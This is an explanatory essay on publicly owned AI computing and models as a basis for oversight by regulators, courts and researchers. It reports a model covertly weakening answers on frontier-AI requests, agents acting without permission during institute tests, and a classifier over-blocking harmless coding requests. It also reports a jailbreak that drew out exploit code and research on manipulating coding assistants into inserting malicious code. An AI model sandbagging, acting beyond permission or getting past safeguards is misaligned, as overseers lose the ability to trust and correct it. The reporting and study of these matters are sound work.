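# Publicly owned AI computing and models as a basis for independent oversight

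## What public AI infrastructure consists of

Public AI infrastructure is the computing power, data, models and running services that public bodies own or fund, and govern for public purposes. It is small compared with private AI infrastructure. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, companies alone made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities alone made one. The most capable models come from a few firms, known as frontier developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

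*The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Washington think tank CNAS, last updated in August 2026, lists 185 government-backed projects. Of these, 59 percent concern computing, 32 percent models and 9 percent data. The usual motives are security, economic growth, support for local languages and less dependence on the United States or China. Oversight is a more specialised purpose. A regulator, a court or an independent research group could use the same machines and models to check AI companies, provided it controls the parts needed for that work.

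### The layers of an AI system

Policy writers usually describe AI as a stack in which each layer depends on those below it, but they divide it into different layers. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a survey from Vanderbilt University, lists hardware, cloud infrastructure, models (including data) and applications. *Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, makes data a separate layer and mentions that others add one for skilled people.

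Chips and data centres form the bottom layer of AI infrastructure. Training and running a model both require vast amounts of arithmetic, and graphics processing units (GPUs) perform many calculations in parallel. According to Stanford HAI, Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Almost no government can own this part of the supply chain, but governments can subsidise factories, restrict exports and choose their suppliers with care. The designers of Dawn, a supercomputer at Cambridge University, picked Intel's GPUs because they worried that CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary software, would tie them to Nvidia's hardware.

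Data centres are more attainable, since a state can buy the chips and house them itself. Stanford HAI counts 44 public or public-private AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia in 2025, against 3 in 2018. A state can also rent computing capacity. India's national programme, IndiaAI, offers discounted access to more than 18,000 GPUs, but the companies that supply them still own them, and the initial term is thirty-six months. Even a state that owns its data centre can still depend on foreign suppliers. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, whose compilers conclude that a national data centre only moves a country's dependence on American technology from one layer to another.

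Training data is the text, images and other material from which developers make a model. Public bodies start from a stronger position here because they already own archives, statistics and library collections. The Dutch national library, the KB, has supplied copyright-free text to GPT-NL, a Dutch language model, and has a seat on the project's content board. A public body has to license publishers' material, which amounts to renting it. Its only control over other data is through the law. Sieker and colleagues point to the European Union's copyright exception for text and data mining, under which rights holders can opt out of commercial training. They also note that the largest companies train on user data from their own platforms, which outsiders cannot obtain.

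A language model consists of an architecture, which is the design of the calculation, and weights, which are the numbers used in it. Training uses computing power and data to set the weights. In pretraining, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, for example with people's ratings of sample answers, so that the model follows instructions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run the model.

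The cost of training a model depends largely on the amount of arithmetic involved, which analysts count in single operations, or FLOP. By June 2025, developers had trained 33 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP each. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* notes that only two of these were European, both from the French company Mistral. Some public bodies train their own models. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public institute, made the Spanish model Alia on its supercomputer MareNostrum 5. Pretraining the South Korean model A.X K1, a large national effort, took about 73 days on 1,024 and later 1,536 Nvidia chips, which works out at roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU hours. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour, and it is the usual unit for grants of public computing time.

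Most governments with a model project avoid this expense by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on local data. Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose their starting model, 14 built on Llama, from the American company Meta. A government that neither trains nor fine-tunes models can still set conditions for those who do. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to make disclosures, and to assess and reduce risks if a model could cause large-scale harm.

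Public programmes can easily overlook inference, the running of a trained model. In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) call weights on their own "inert" because somebody must load them onto GPUs, keep the service up and pay for every query. ChatGPT reportedly cost OpenAI up to $700,000 a day to run in 2023. Research funders sometimes pay for training but seldom for inference. Sieker and colleagues observe that public supercomputers serve many sciences at once and are not available for running AI services.

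An oversight body can rent inference by sending queries to a company's programming interface (API), or it can self-host, running the model's weights on machines it controls so that no outside firm can see the queries or change the model. Dutch public bodies are moving toward self-hosting. *Vlam in de ai-pan bij rijksambtenaren* (Monterie, 2026) describes Vlam, a government chat tool that is due to be rolled out broadly in the second half of 2026 as the civil service's alternative to commercial products. GPT-NL's engineers install their model on each pilot customer's premises, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live*. A public body can only regulate services that it neither runs nor rents, as Utah did in 2025 when it required mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

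Skilled staff are the only layer a state cannot own. It can hire them, pay for their training (IndiaAI funds degrees up to the doctorate) or contract with firms that employ them. Sitaraman and Parek warn that contracting leaves officials knowing less about the technology, which makes them worse at buying and regulating it. That seems plausible, but they cite Jennifer Pahlka's book on government and digital technology in general rather than a comparison of AI programmes.

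### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

How much an outsider can learn about a model depends on what its developer releases. Anthropic's Claude is closed, so users can query it but cannot access its weights. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is open-weight, so anyone can download, run and alter its 671 billion weights. Within a week, other developers had posted more than 500 derived versions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. However, DeepSeek did not release the training data. OLMo, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, is fully open because the institute publishes the weights, training code and training data. A researcher can check what went into OLMo and, with enough compute, train it again.

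Many people use "open source" more loosely than these definitions allow, applying it to any model they can download. Sieker and colleagues reserve the phrase for releases that include code, data and documentation. Meta has promoted Llama as open source, but Tan and colleagues point out that its licence restricts use and that Meta can revoke it. Some releases fall in between. The European consortium OpenEuroLLM released Prelude 9B with its weights, training code, logs and a large part of its training data, according to WATTBA's *Europees open AI-model Prelude laat iedereen zien hoe het is gemaakt* (2026).

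Few prominent models are fully open. By Stanford HAI's count, developers offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an API and published open-source training code for only four.

### Four properties that "public" can mean

Calling AI infrastructure "public" can mean that public money paid for it, that a public body owns it, that the public may inspect and reuse it, or that nobody sells it for profit. Openness lets examiners look inside a model, while public ownership lets a public body decide how long the model stays available and on what terms. Public funding guarantees neither access nor control unless the grant terms require it.

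The AI model A.X K1 is publicly funded but not publicly owned. South Korea's science ministry supported it with grants, but a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom built it, and SK Telecom procured the GPUs itself and remains in charge of the model. The weights are free to download under a licence that permits commercial use.

GPT-NL is a Dutch language model that non-profit bodies developed with public money, but it is only partly open. The Dutch economics ministry provided €13.5 million, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026). The developers were the research organisation TNO, the education and research network SURF, and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. They trained the model on the national supercomputer, Snellius, using only lawfully sourced data, according to HSD Foundation's *GPT-NL Brings Generative AI to Dutch Municipalities* (2026). TNO's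 announcement, *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023), described the model as open. TNO publishes the source code but releases the weights only under a controlled licence, so that it knows who uses the model and can tell them about changes. Pilot customers pay towards the research.

DeepSeek-R1 is open-weight, although a private company made it for commercial purposes. OLMo is open and non-commercial, but no government owns it, and the Allen Institute trained it on Google's computers.

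### How the idea took shape

In 2019, before the current wave of chatbots, Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Ganesh Sitaraman called in the *New York Times* for a public research consortium on AI. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, defined "public AI" as publicly accessible models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. They described several forms it could take, including a public option alongside private services, a national agency modelled on a health service, and library-like organisations that would help people use a range of models.

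Three papers followed in 2024 and disagreed about the state's role. The Public AI Network, a group of advocates, called for public access, accountability and permanence, which it thought possible without direct public ownership. The Mozilla Foundation wanted an ecosystem that neither large technology firms nor national governments could dominate. Sitaraman and Alex Pascal, also at Vanderbilt, went furthest, calling for a stack that the public funds, owns and operates, along with utility-style regulation of private AI companies. Early the next year, *Computing Commons*, a report by Davies and Vipra (2025) for Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, examined "public compute", meaning government-funded programmes that provide computing power to particular groups.

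By May 2025, when both the Vanderbilt survey and the Bertelsmann white paper appeared, the subject had widened from models to the whole stack. In the survey, Sitaraman and Parek include only government efforts and leave out open-source projects without government backing. In the white paper, Sieker and colleagues require public control, which can mean oversight, funding or production, and rank projects on a six-level "gradient of publicness". The EU's AI Factories, supercomputing centres with a mix of public and private finance, are at level three, OLMo is at level five and Alia is at level six. They describe the top level as free from commercial dependencies, which is too generous, since they also acknowledge that even massive public investment in data centres would leave a country reliant on Nvidia's GPUs.

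### Four government approaches

Sitaraman and Parek sort existing programmes by who does the work. In outsourced provision, the government obtains computing or models from companies. Their example is the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to resources mostly donated by AI firms and other private entities. This is the quickest route, but it leaves a government most reliant on its suppliers. Networked collaboration channels public money through universities and non-profit institutes. New York State does this with Empire AI, a computing centre in Buffalo whose partner universities guide the technical decisions. Such networks train people and support research with no obvious profit, but they struggle to reach the scale of private industry.

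Under state-corporate fusion, the model in China and the United Arab Emirates, the state acts through firms that it partly owns or strongly influences. Members of the Emirati royal families invest in AI projects and also head government agencies. This gives the government a direct role in development but makes it hard for outsiders to tell public benefit from private gain. Under a public option, by contrast, the government builds and runs a service alongside an independent private market. Japan's ABCI computing system, which is open to both public researchers and commercial users, is a modest example. Public options require steady spending and capable staff for years.

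One country can follow several of these patterns. The United Arab Emirates, for example, appears under fusion for its investment strategy and under public options for Falcon, a language model for Arabic speakers.

### What overseers would do with it

Regulators would gain practical knowledge of AI, and Vincent and colleagues hold that regulating from a distance cannot replace the experience of building it. A regulator could also self-host a model to search the documents that a company hands over in an investigation, without revealing its questions to any AI firm. It could also rehearse a test on a public model before applying it to a private one.

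That paper does not discuss courts, but their needs can be inferred. A judge or a court-appointed expert may have to keep evidence confidential and let both parties repeat a test, which requires a model that stays the same throughout a case. The closest existing example of such a user is the Netherlands Forensic Institute, which examines evidence for criminal cases. It helped develop GPT-NL and is among the first to try it.

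Researchers most want access to a model's internals. With the weights, they can record and alter the model's internal calculations as it runs, which an ordinary commercial API does not allow. Vincent and colleagues explain that outside tests of a closed model are easier to misread because the tester does not know whether one model or several produced the answer, or what filters the company applied to the question. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, already runs open-weight models on shared machines so that researchers can experiment on the models' internals without their own GPUs.

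## The case that overseers should not depend on the companies they oversee

The case for giving oversight bodies AI of their own has four premises:

1. Oversight bodies increasingly use AI in their work, or study it.
2. The best AI belongs to the companies they oversee.
3. Depending on those companies can distort oversight or stop it.
4. Public AI infrastructure removes the dependence.

Overseers can depend on a company's model as a tool or as the subject of their tests. A judge who searches case law with Claude could use another good model instead, but an institute that tests Claude for dangerous abilities needs Claude itself. Public infrastructure can therefore meet the judge's need far more easily than the institute's.

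### Who already relies on frontier models

*An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a 2026 survey of 112 US federal judges, more than 60 percent of whom had used at least one AI tool in their work. Only 22 percent used AI weekly or daily, and about 20 percent formally prohibited it in their chambers. The judges also preferred products from familiar legal publishers, such as Westlaw and Lexis, to general models like Claude or ChatGPT. They therefore rely less directly on frontier developers than the 60 percent figure suggests.

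Public evaluation institutes rely on developers much more, because their job is to test the newest models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) often test models before release, with the developer's cooperation. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promised its US government partners early access, technical staff to work alongside their evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for testing and research. Those evaluators would then check Anthropic's models partly with computing power that Anthropic provides.

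Overseers that avoid frontier developers may have to use weaker tools, at least for now. Ho and Martin report asking for a list of all federal crimes in the US Code. Westlaw's AI survey tool found fewer than half as many provisions as Google's Gemini Deep Research, and invented 121. They expect a court running AI on its own premises would have to use smaller, open models, although they think the gap with frontier models is closing.

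### Access withdrawn

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It required Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI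 Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and argued that a narrow jailbreak should not force the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. This is one party's account, and the government has published no comparable analysis.

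Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

European politicians treated the shutdown as proof of a danger they had long discussed. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. The European Commission was more restrained. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against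 partners", Techzine reported. Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, described Europe as an economic opportunity rather than a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

European researchers agreed less about what to do. The Decoder found some calling for massive joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that if European models trailed by only a few percentage points, closing the gap might not justify the cost. The Commission had already published its plans on 3 June, nine days before the shutdown, including a proposed law meant to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years.

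The June episode supports the argument from dependence, although a government caused the loss and the developer objected to it. An overseer abroad therefore has to worry about the company's home government as well as the company. The reported victims were ordinary users. Carns did not mention a regulator or a court, and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

In September an oversight body lost access to a company's new model. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK's AISI, although it gave access to comparable US organisations, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic has not publicly explained why. Later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from AISI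 until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer for testing "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing mandatory. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before the decision, and its dependence on companies had not stopped it from bluntly criticizing how AI agents behave. In August it caught agents from both OpenAI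 and Anthropic acting without permission during its tests. No evidence links that finding to Anthropic's decision a few weeks later, but an institute that depends on companies for access can never be sure that criticizing them won't lose it access to the next model.

### The model changes, or the overseer sees a different one

Developers often revise and retire their models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, so anyone who had tested it there could no longer repeat the test in that product. This is a problem for courts, where the parties may need to repeat a test years after the event, and for regulators that want to compare a model's behaviour before and after a complaint.

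A model can also change while keeping its name. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases, but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Someone who ran the same coding tests in June and July could have got different results, and some of the July answers could have come from Opus 4.8. The publicly known complaints about such changes come from ordinary users and developers. Oversight bodies could foreseeably face the same problem, but there is no public record of one doing so.

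A company could also deliberately show its overseers a different product. Ho and Martin give a real example, though it involves a taxi app. Uber identified police regulators and showed them a simulated version of its app, full of "phantom cars" that never arrived. Ho and Martin fear that judges could similarly be given a sanitised chatbot that lacks the features at issue in a case.

The closest AI case so far is the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its system card, a 319-page safety document, disclosed that the model would deliberately weaken its answers to requests about building frontier AI without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect roughly 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers were furious, and the company reversed the policy within about a day (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). In a statement quoted by Willison (2026),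 Anthropic said that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and ship sooner. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Unlike Uber, Anthropic based its restriction on the subject of a request rather than the identity of the person making it, and had disclosed the practice, though only deep in a long document. But an outside group measuring how well Fable 5 could help build more advanced AI would still have seen weakened answers, and might have concluded that the model was less capable than it was. No regulator has reported being misled in this way.

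### Questions that reveal an overseer's thinking

A judge's prompts to an AI model can show which arguments seem persuasive, which facts look doubtful and how a draft ruling is developing. That record would be valuable to the company that runs the model if it is a party to the case or expects to be in a similar one. Ho and Martin warn that a firm should not be able to revise its litigation strategy based on a judge's prompt history. A regulator faces the same danger if it uses a company's model to search documents from an investigation into that company.

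Even if a user switches off the setting that lets a company train on their conversations, the company may still keep them so that staff can review suspected abuse, or to personalise the account, and it can change its terms later. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to accept 30-day retention of their data so that it could study jailbreaks. The purpose was reasonable, but the company would hold a judge's prompts for a month.

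Judges' offices put sensitive work into AI tools. Two federal judges have acknowledged that people in their chambers used AI to draft orders that contained invented material. No public evidence shows that a developer has used an overseer's queries against the overseer. That risk remains hypothetical, though such misuse would be hard to detect.

### Training choices and legal interpretation

Judges often have to decide what the words of a statute or contract ordinarily mean, and some have asked a language model. Kevin Newsom, a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, did so in two cases. One was about whether "landscaping" in an insurance contract included installing an in-ground trampoline, and the other was about whether threatening robbery victims at gunpoint counted as "physical restraint". In *Ross v. United States*, Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court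 of Appeals cited ChatGPT's answers to support a dissent, but the court's main opinion rejected ChatGPT as a reliable guide to common knowledge.

In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) argue that such reliance gives influence to AI developers. Pretraining on large amounts of text might give a model a rough sense of everyday usage, but post-training deliberately moves it away from that usage. The examples used in post-training come from a small number of academics, industry researchers and data workers, and increasingly from other models. ChatGPT's overuse of "delve" is a harmless example of the effect. The word is much more common in the business and formal English of Nigeria and Kenya, where many of the workers who produced ChatGPT's post-training data live.

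Developers can also shape answers on purpose. Users discovered that xAI's Grok 3 had an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company's head of engineering blamed an employee who had acted without asking, and said the change had been reversed. Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for existing legislation that could inspire a law narrowly aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and the model refused. When they asked about Anthropic instead, it suggested the EU's Digital Markets Act. This single comparison doesn't show whether OpenAI intended the difference.

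Judges already rely on clerks and dictionaries, but Curl and colleagues argue that relying on a company's AI model is different. Judges choose and employ their own clerks, whereas a company can alter its model at any time. Unlike a dictionary, which only defines words in isolation, a model applies them to the facts of the case, which tempts judges to defer to it.

The extent of the distortion is uncertain. Ho and Martin describe an experiment in which language models did about as well as judges at predicting what most people took a phrase to mean. They also cite research showing that models' answers shift with the exact wording of the prompt, so the person asking may influence the result as much as the developer does. Judges have openly used commercial models to interpret legal texts, which gives developers a way to influence rulings, but nobody has shown that a developer's choices changed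 the outcome of a case.

### The reply from contracts and competition

Most of these problems resemble those of any large software purchase, and customers have ways of dealing with them. Ho and Martin want the US judiciary to negotiate as a single buyer and give judges several companies' models in a sandbox that the courts control. The contracts would ban training on judges' prompts, require the companies to keep no data and to announce material changes to their models, and limit their ability to offer judges a different product from everyone else's. If one company's models became unavailable, judges could use another's.

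Using several suppliers is a strong reply to this case where the overseer only needs a tool. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 remained available throughout the June shutdown, so a court with several suppliers would have lost the newest model for less than three weeks and could have kept working. Competition also helps with confidentiality, since a judge hearing a case against OpenAI could use Claude. This safeguard fails only when a case concerns the whole industry, or when the best model comes with compulsory data retention, as Fable 5 did.

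Contracts are less effective against changes to a model. Advance notice gives a court time to save its results but does not keep the old version running. A developer could promise to preserve a version for several years, but it would have to keep maintaining a service that few other customers wanted.

Rules against giving overseers a substituted product are hard to enforce. An overseer's staff could open ordinary accounts and compare the answers with those from the official service, which would expose anything as crude as Uber's phantom cars. Subtle weakening is harder to catch. The public learned of Fable 5's hidden limits because Anthropic disclosed them.

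Contracts do almost nothing to reduce the risk of a government cutting off access, because no commercial contract overrides an export control order. Switching between American suppliers protects customers only partly. In the same month as the Fable 5 shutdown, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). CNBC then reported, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, that OpenAI and Anthropic would need explicit government approval for their lists of early-access partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would go to court if a government ordered it to suspend services there, but a lawsuit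 could easily take longer than an 18-day shutdown.

Developers also still influence interpretation, because their choices are built into the model's weights. Consulting several models can reveal a quirk unique to one company's models, but not a bias that all the models share.

### How much dependence public infrastructure removes

Self-hosting addresses many of the problems that contracts leave unsolved, because the developer can no longer switch the model off, update it without notice or read users' questions. South Korea's Supreme Court is going further by developing its own model, specialised for sentencing and trained on internal court data, at a cost of more than $7 million. Ho and Martin doubt that US courts could do the same, since they struggle with staff shortages and even basic document management.

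These benefits come from holding the weights and controlling the machines. A court could get them by running a private company's open-weight model on machines it controls, so they alone do not justify building a public model. Building one adds a say in how the model is trained and whether anyone produces a successor, but it does not make those choices neutral. Public infrastructure also depends on suppliers and is subject to political control. A judge who asked a government's model what a statute means would be exposed to the influence of its public developers, which is awkward when the government is a party to the case. Curl and colleagues offer a simpler solution to this problem, which is for judges not to treat any language model as a source of ordinary meaning.

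The fourth premise fails when the overseer has to test a private model. Even with the best public model, AISI could not have examined Mythos 5.1 in September, because it had no right to demand access. The EU has such a right in law. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the AI Act allows the EU's AI Office to request information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and bring in independent experts. It adds that developers are reluctant to give the office access because it is a regulator, and that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining the term. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, could begin testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and by then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1.

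## First view: public computing for researchers

Some supporters of public AI infrastructure want the state to supply computing power and leave models to others. They argue that outsiders cannot learn much about AI without running their own experiments, which now cost more than universities can afford. Researchers would decide how to use the computing power. One team might study the inner workings of a company's open-weight model while another trained a small model from scratch, and no official would have to choose between the two projects.

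The policy writer Dean Ball made this case early in 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*. At the time, Stanford had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. Ball reported that the leading companies had already tried most of the ideas academics were trying, often on a larger scale, and that many of these companies had become more secretive. They might know things about controlling AI systems that the public did not. He thought it was crucial for public research to at least keep pace, and he named alignment (how consistently a model obeys human values) and interpretability (how it works inside) as large unsolved problems.

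Ball was sceptical of regulation. He had just criticised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, but he liked its plan for a public computing cluster and wanted the federal government to build one instead. Public computing is appealing partly because people can support it without agreeing on what rules AI companies should face. It would help oversight indirectly, because regulators and courts would have more independent researchers to turn to for tests, expert testimony and recruitment.

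### From task force to pilot

The main American attempt to supply such computing is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress ordered a study of the idea in 2020. In June 2021, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office appointed a task force of 12 people from universities, government and private organisations, including a vice president of Google Cloud. The task force set out its plan in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023).

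The task force proposed a federation in which many federal agencies would pay for computers, datasets and software in different places, and one non-government "Operating Entity" would connect these resources through a single website. It estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of this, $2.25 billion, would pay for the resources, in instalments of $750 million every two years so that the equipment stayed current. The Operating Entity would need another $55 million to $65 million a year, and an outside evaluator $5 million. The task force listed AI auditing, testing and safety among the fields that would benefit, and wanted civil-society groups to be able to use the resource to evaluate AI.

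NSF launched the NAIRR Pilot in January 2024, under an executive order from President Biden, without waiting for Congress to fund the full plan. The pilot relied on existing federal computers and contributions from companies. The first call for projects had a safety theme and covered interpretability, resistance to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make a model fail) and ways to ensure that models satisfy "safety guarantees". The first round of awards went to 35 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF, DoE Award 35 Projects First Round Access to NAIRR Pilot*. A much broader call opened in May 2024.

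The pilot had connected over 400 research teams and educators with resources after 18 months, and about 900 after two and a half years. NSF gives a slightly different total of over 800 research projects, perhaps because it leaves out some of the teaching. A Republican and a Democrat in Congress reintroduced a bill in March 2025 to write NAIRR into law, but it was still pending a year later, according to OpenMined's *Two Years In*. The 2025 version would let the programme accept private donations.

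### How a researcher gets computing time

The pilot's resources come from public bodies and companies. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* lists university supercomputers that NSF supports, such as Delta, Frontera and Expanse. Energy Department laboratories also provide machines. OpenMined, a non-profit that contributes privacy software, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among its fellow partners. These companies give computing time, access to models, software and expert help.

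NSF announced one of the larger gifts, a million GPU hours on Nvidia's H100 chips from the cloud company Voltage Park. That is a lot for experiments on existing models, but South Korea's A.X K1 needed roughly two to three times as much for pretraining alone.

Under the pilot's rules, an application goes through five steps:

1. The researcher picks a resource from an online catalogue, or selects "Choose for me" and describes what the project needs, such as the number of GPU hours and the types of GPU on which its code already runs.
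2. The researcher writes a proposal of up to three pages that justifies the amount requested. There is no upper limit.
3. Reviewers assess the proposals in monthly batches. Anyone who applies by the 15th should have an answer by the end of that month, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, or by the end of the next, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.
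4. If a good proposal needs more than the chosen resource can spare, the organisers move it to another with room.
5. The successful team gets access for 12 months.

An award does not include money for the research itself, so a team needs a grant or a salary from elsewhere. This makes NAIRR users vulnerable to cuts in other programmes. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began terminating grants in April 2025, including some on deepfake detection and other AI topics, after Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency judged them too focused on diversity. A team that loses its grant may no longer have the staff to use its computing time.

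Contributors also have some influence over who uses their resources. In August 2025 NSF added a "Deep Partnership" track for research teams that work closely with one contributor. OpenMined reviewed the proposals that sought its help, found that some did not fit, and then needed NAIRR's allocations group to approve the project it wanted. It also complained that in the first year proposals were rejected "without clear recourse", though it thinks the process has since improved. OpenMined has no obvious reason to avoid scrutiny, but a frontier developer choosing among proposals might prefer projects that do not embarrass it.

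### What the Operations Center does and does not own

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. In September 2025 NSF published *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), inviting bids for a permanent organiser. This followed a recommendation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which Ball had helped to draft while working at the White House. On 1 September 2026 NSF announced that the San Diego Supercomputer Center would run the new NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is $35 million over five years, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* (2026). Dan Stanzione, who heads the Texas centre, had served on the task force.

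The Operations Center coordinates suppliers, builds the application website, trains and supports users, and convenes a forum in which users elect their own chair. The center should replace the pilot's website within a year. NSF will review the center's performance after two years, and further funding depends on the results, NAIRR's priorities and the money available.

NSF explicitly ruled out using the award to do research, to buy or run the computers that researchers use, or to hold competitions that decide which resources join NAIRR. The Operations Center therefore mainly arranges access to computers that others run. Its two host universities do run large public machines, including NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, but under separate funding.

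The award comes to $7 million a year. The pilot served about 900 teams in two and a half years, or 360 a year, so at the same pace the Operations Center would have around $19,000 for each new team. That money has to cover the website, training and support staff, and none of it pays for computing.

The Operating Entity in the 2023 plan would have done similar work for $55 million to $65 million a year. The Operations Center's $7 million is 11 to 13 percent of that. Comparing it with the plan's full cost, about $433 million a year, would exaggerate the shortfall because most of that money was for machines and data. Federal agencies still pay for many of those through other budgets, and companies donate others.

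Even so, the award does not replace the $750 million that the task force wanted every two years for new resources. NSF plans to link the Operations Center to separate programmes for regional computing hubs and scientific data, but NAIRR's computing capacity still depends on what agencies and companies choose to provide. The Operations Center also does not move NAIRR toward the "truly public cloud" that Ball thought would be necessary in the long run. He had praised the pilot for subsidising access to commercial clouds, but he favoured a public one because owning machines costs less than renting them.

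### How much of the research concerns safety

The share of NAIRR projects that study AI safety, interpretability or auditing is unclear. NSF's 2026 overview, *NAIRR at 2 years*, gives no breakdown by subject. The 35 projects in the first, safety-themed round make up about 4 percent of the 900 or so teams served by mid-2026. The true share could be higher or lower, because the organisers could admit projects on other subjects to that round and have supported safety research since. In the broader call, safety, reliability, security and privacy formed one of 13 focus areas. Others included cancer treatment, farming and manufacturing.

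Two of the five projects NSF highlighted bear directly on oversight. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could subtly manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting malicious code while its output still looked normal, and found that such attacks were a real risk. The other project is Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric, the shared service for experiments on models' internals. It may be the best example of this view's promise, because one grant of computing time can support experiments by many other teams.

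The remaining three are about identifying farm pests, radiotherapy for cervical cancer, and a simulated environment that tests whether AI can untie knots. None of the five audits a company's product. NSF picked them as success stories, so they are weak evidence of what the typical project is like.

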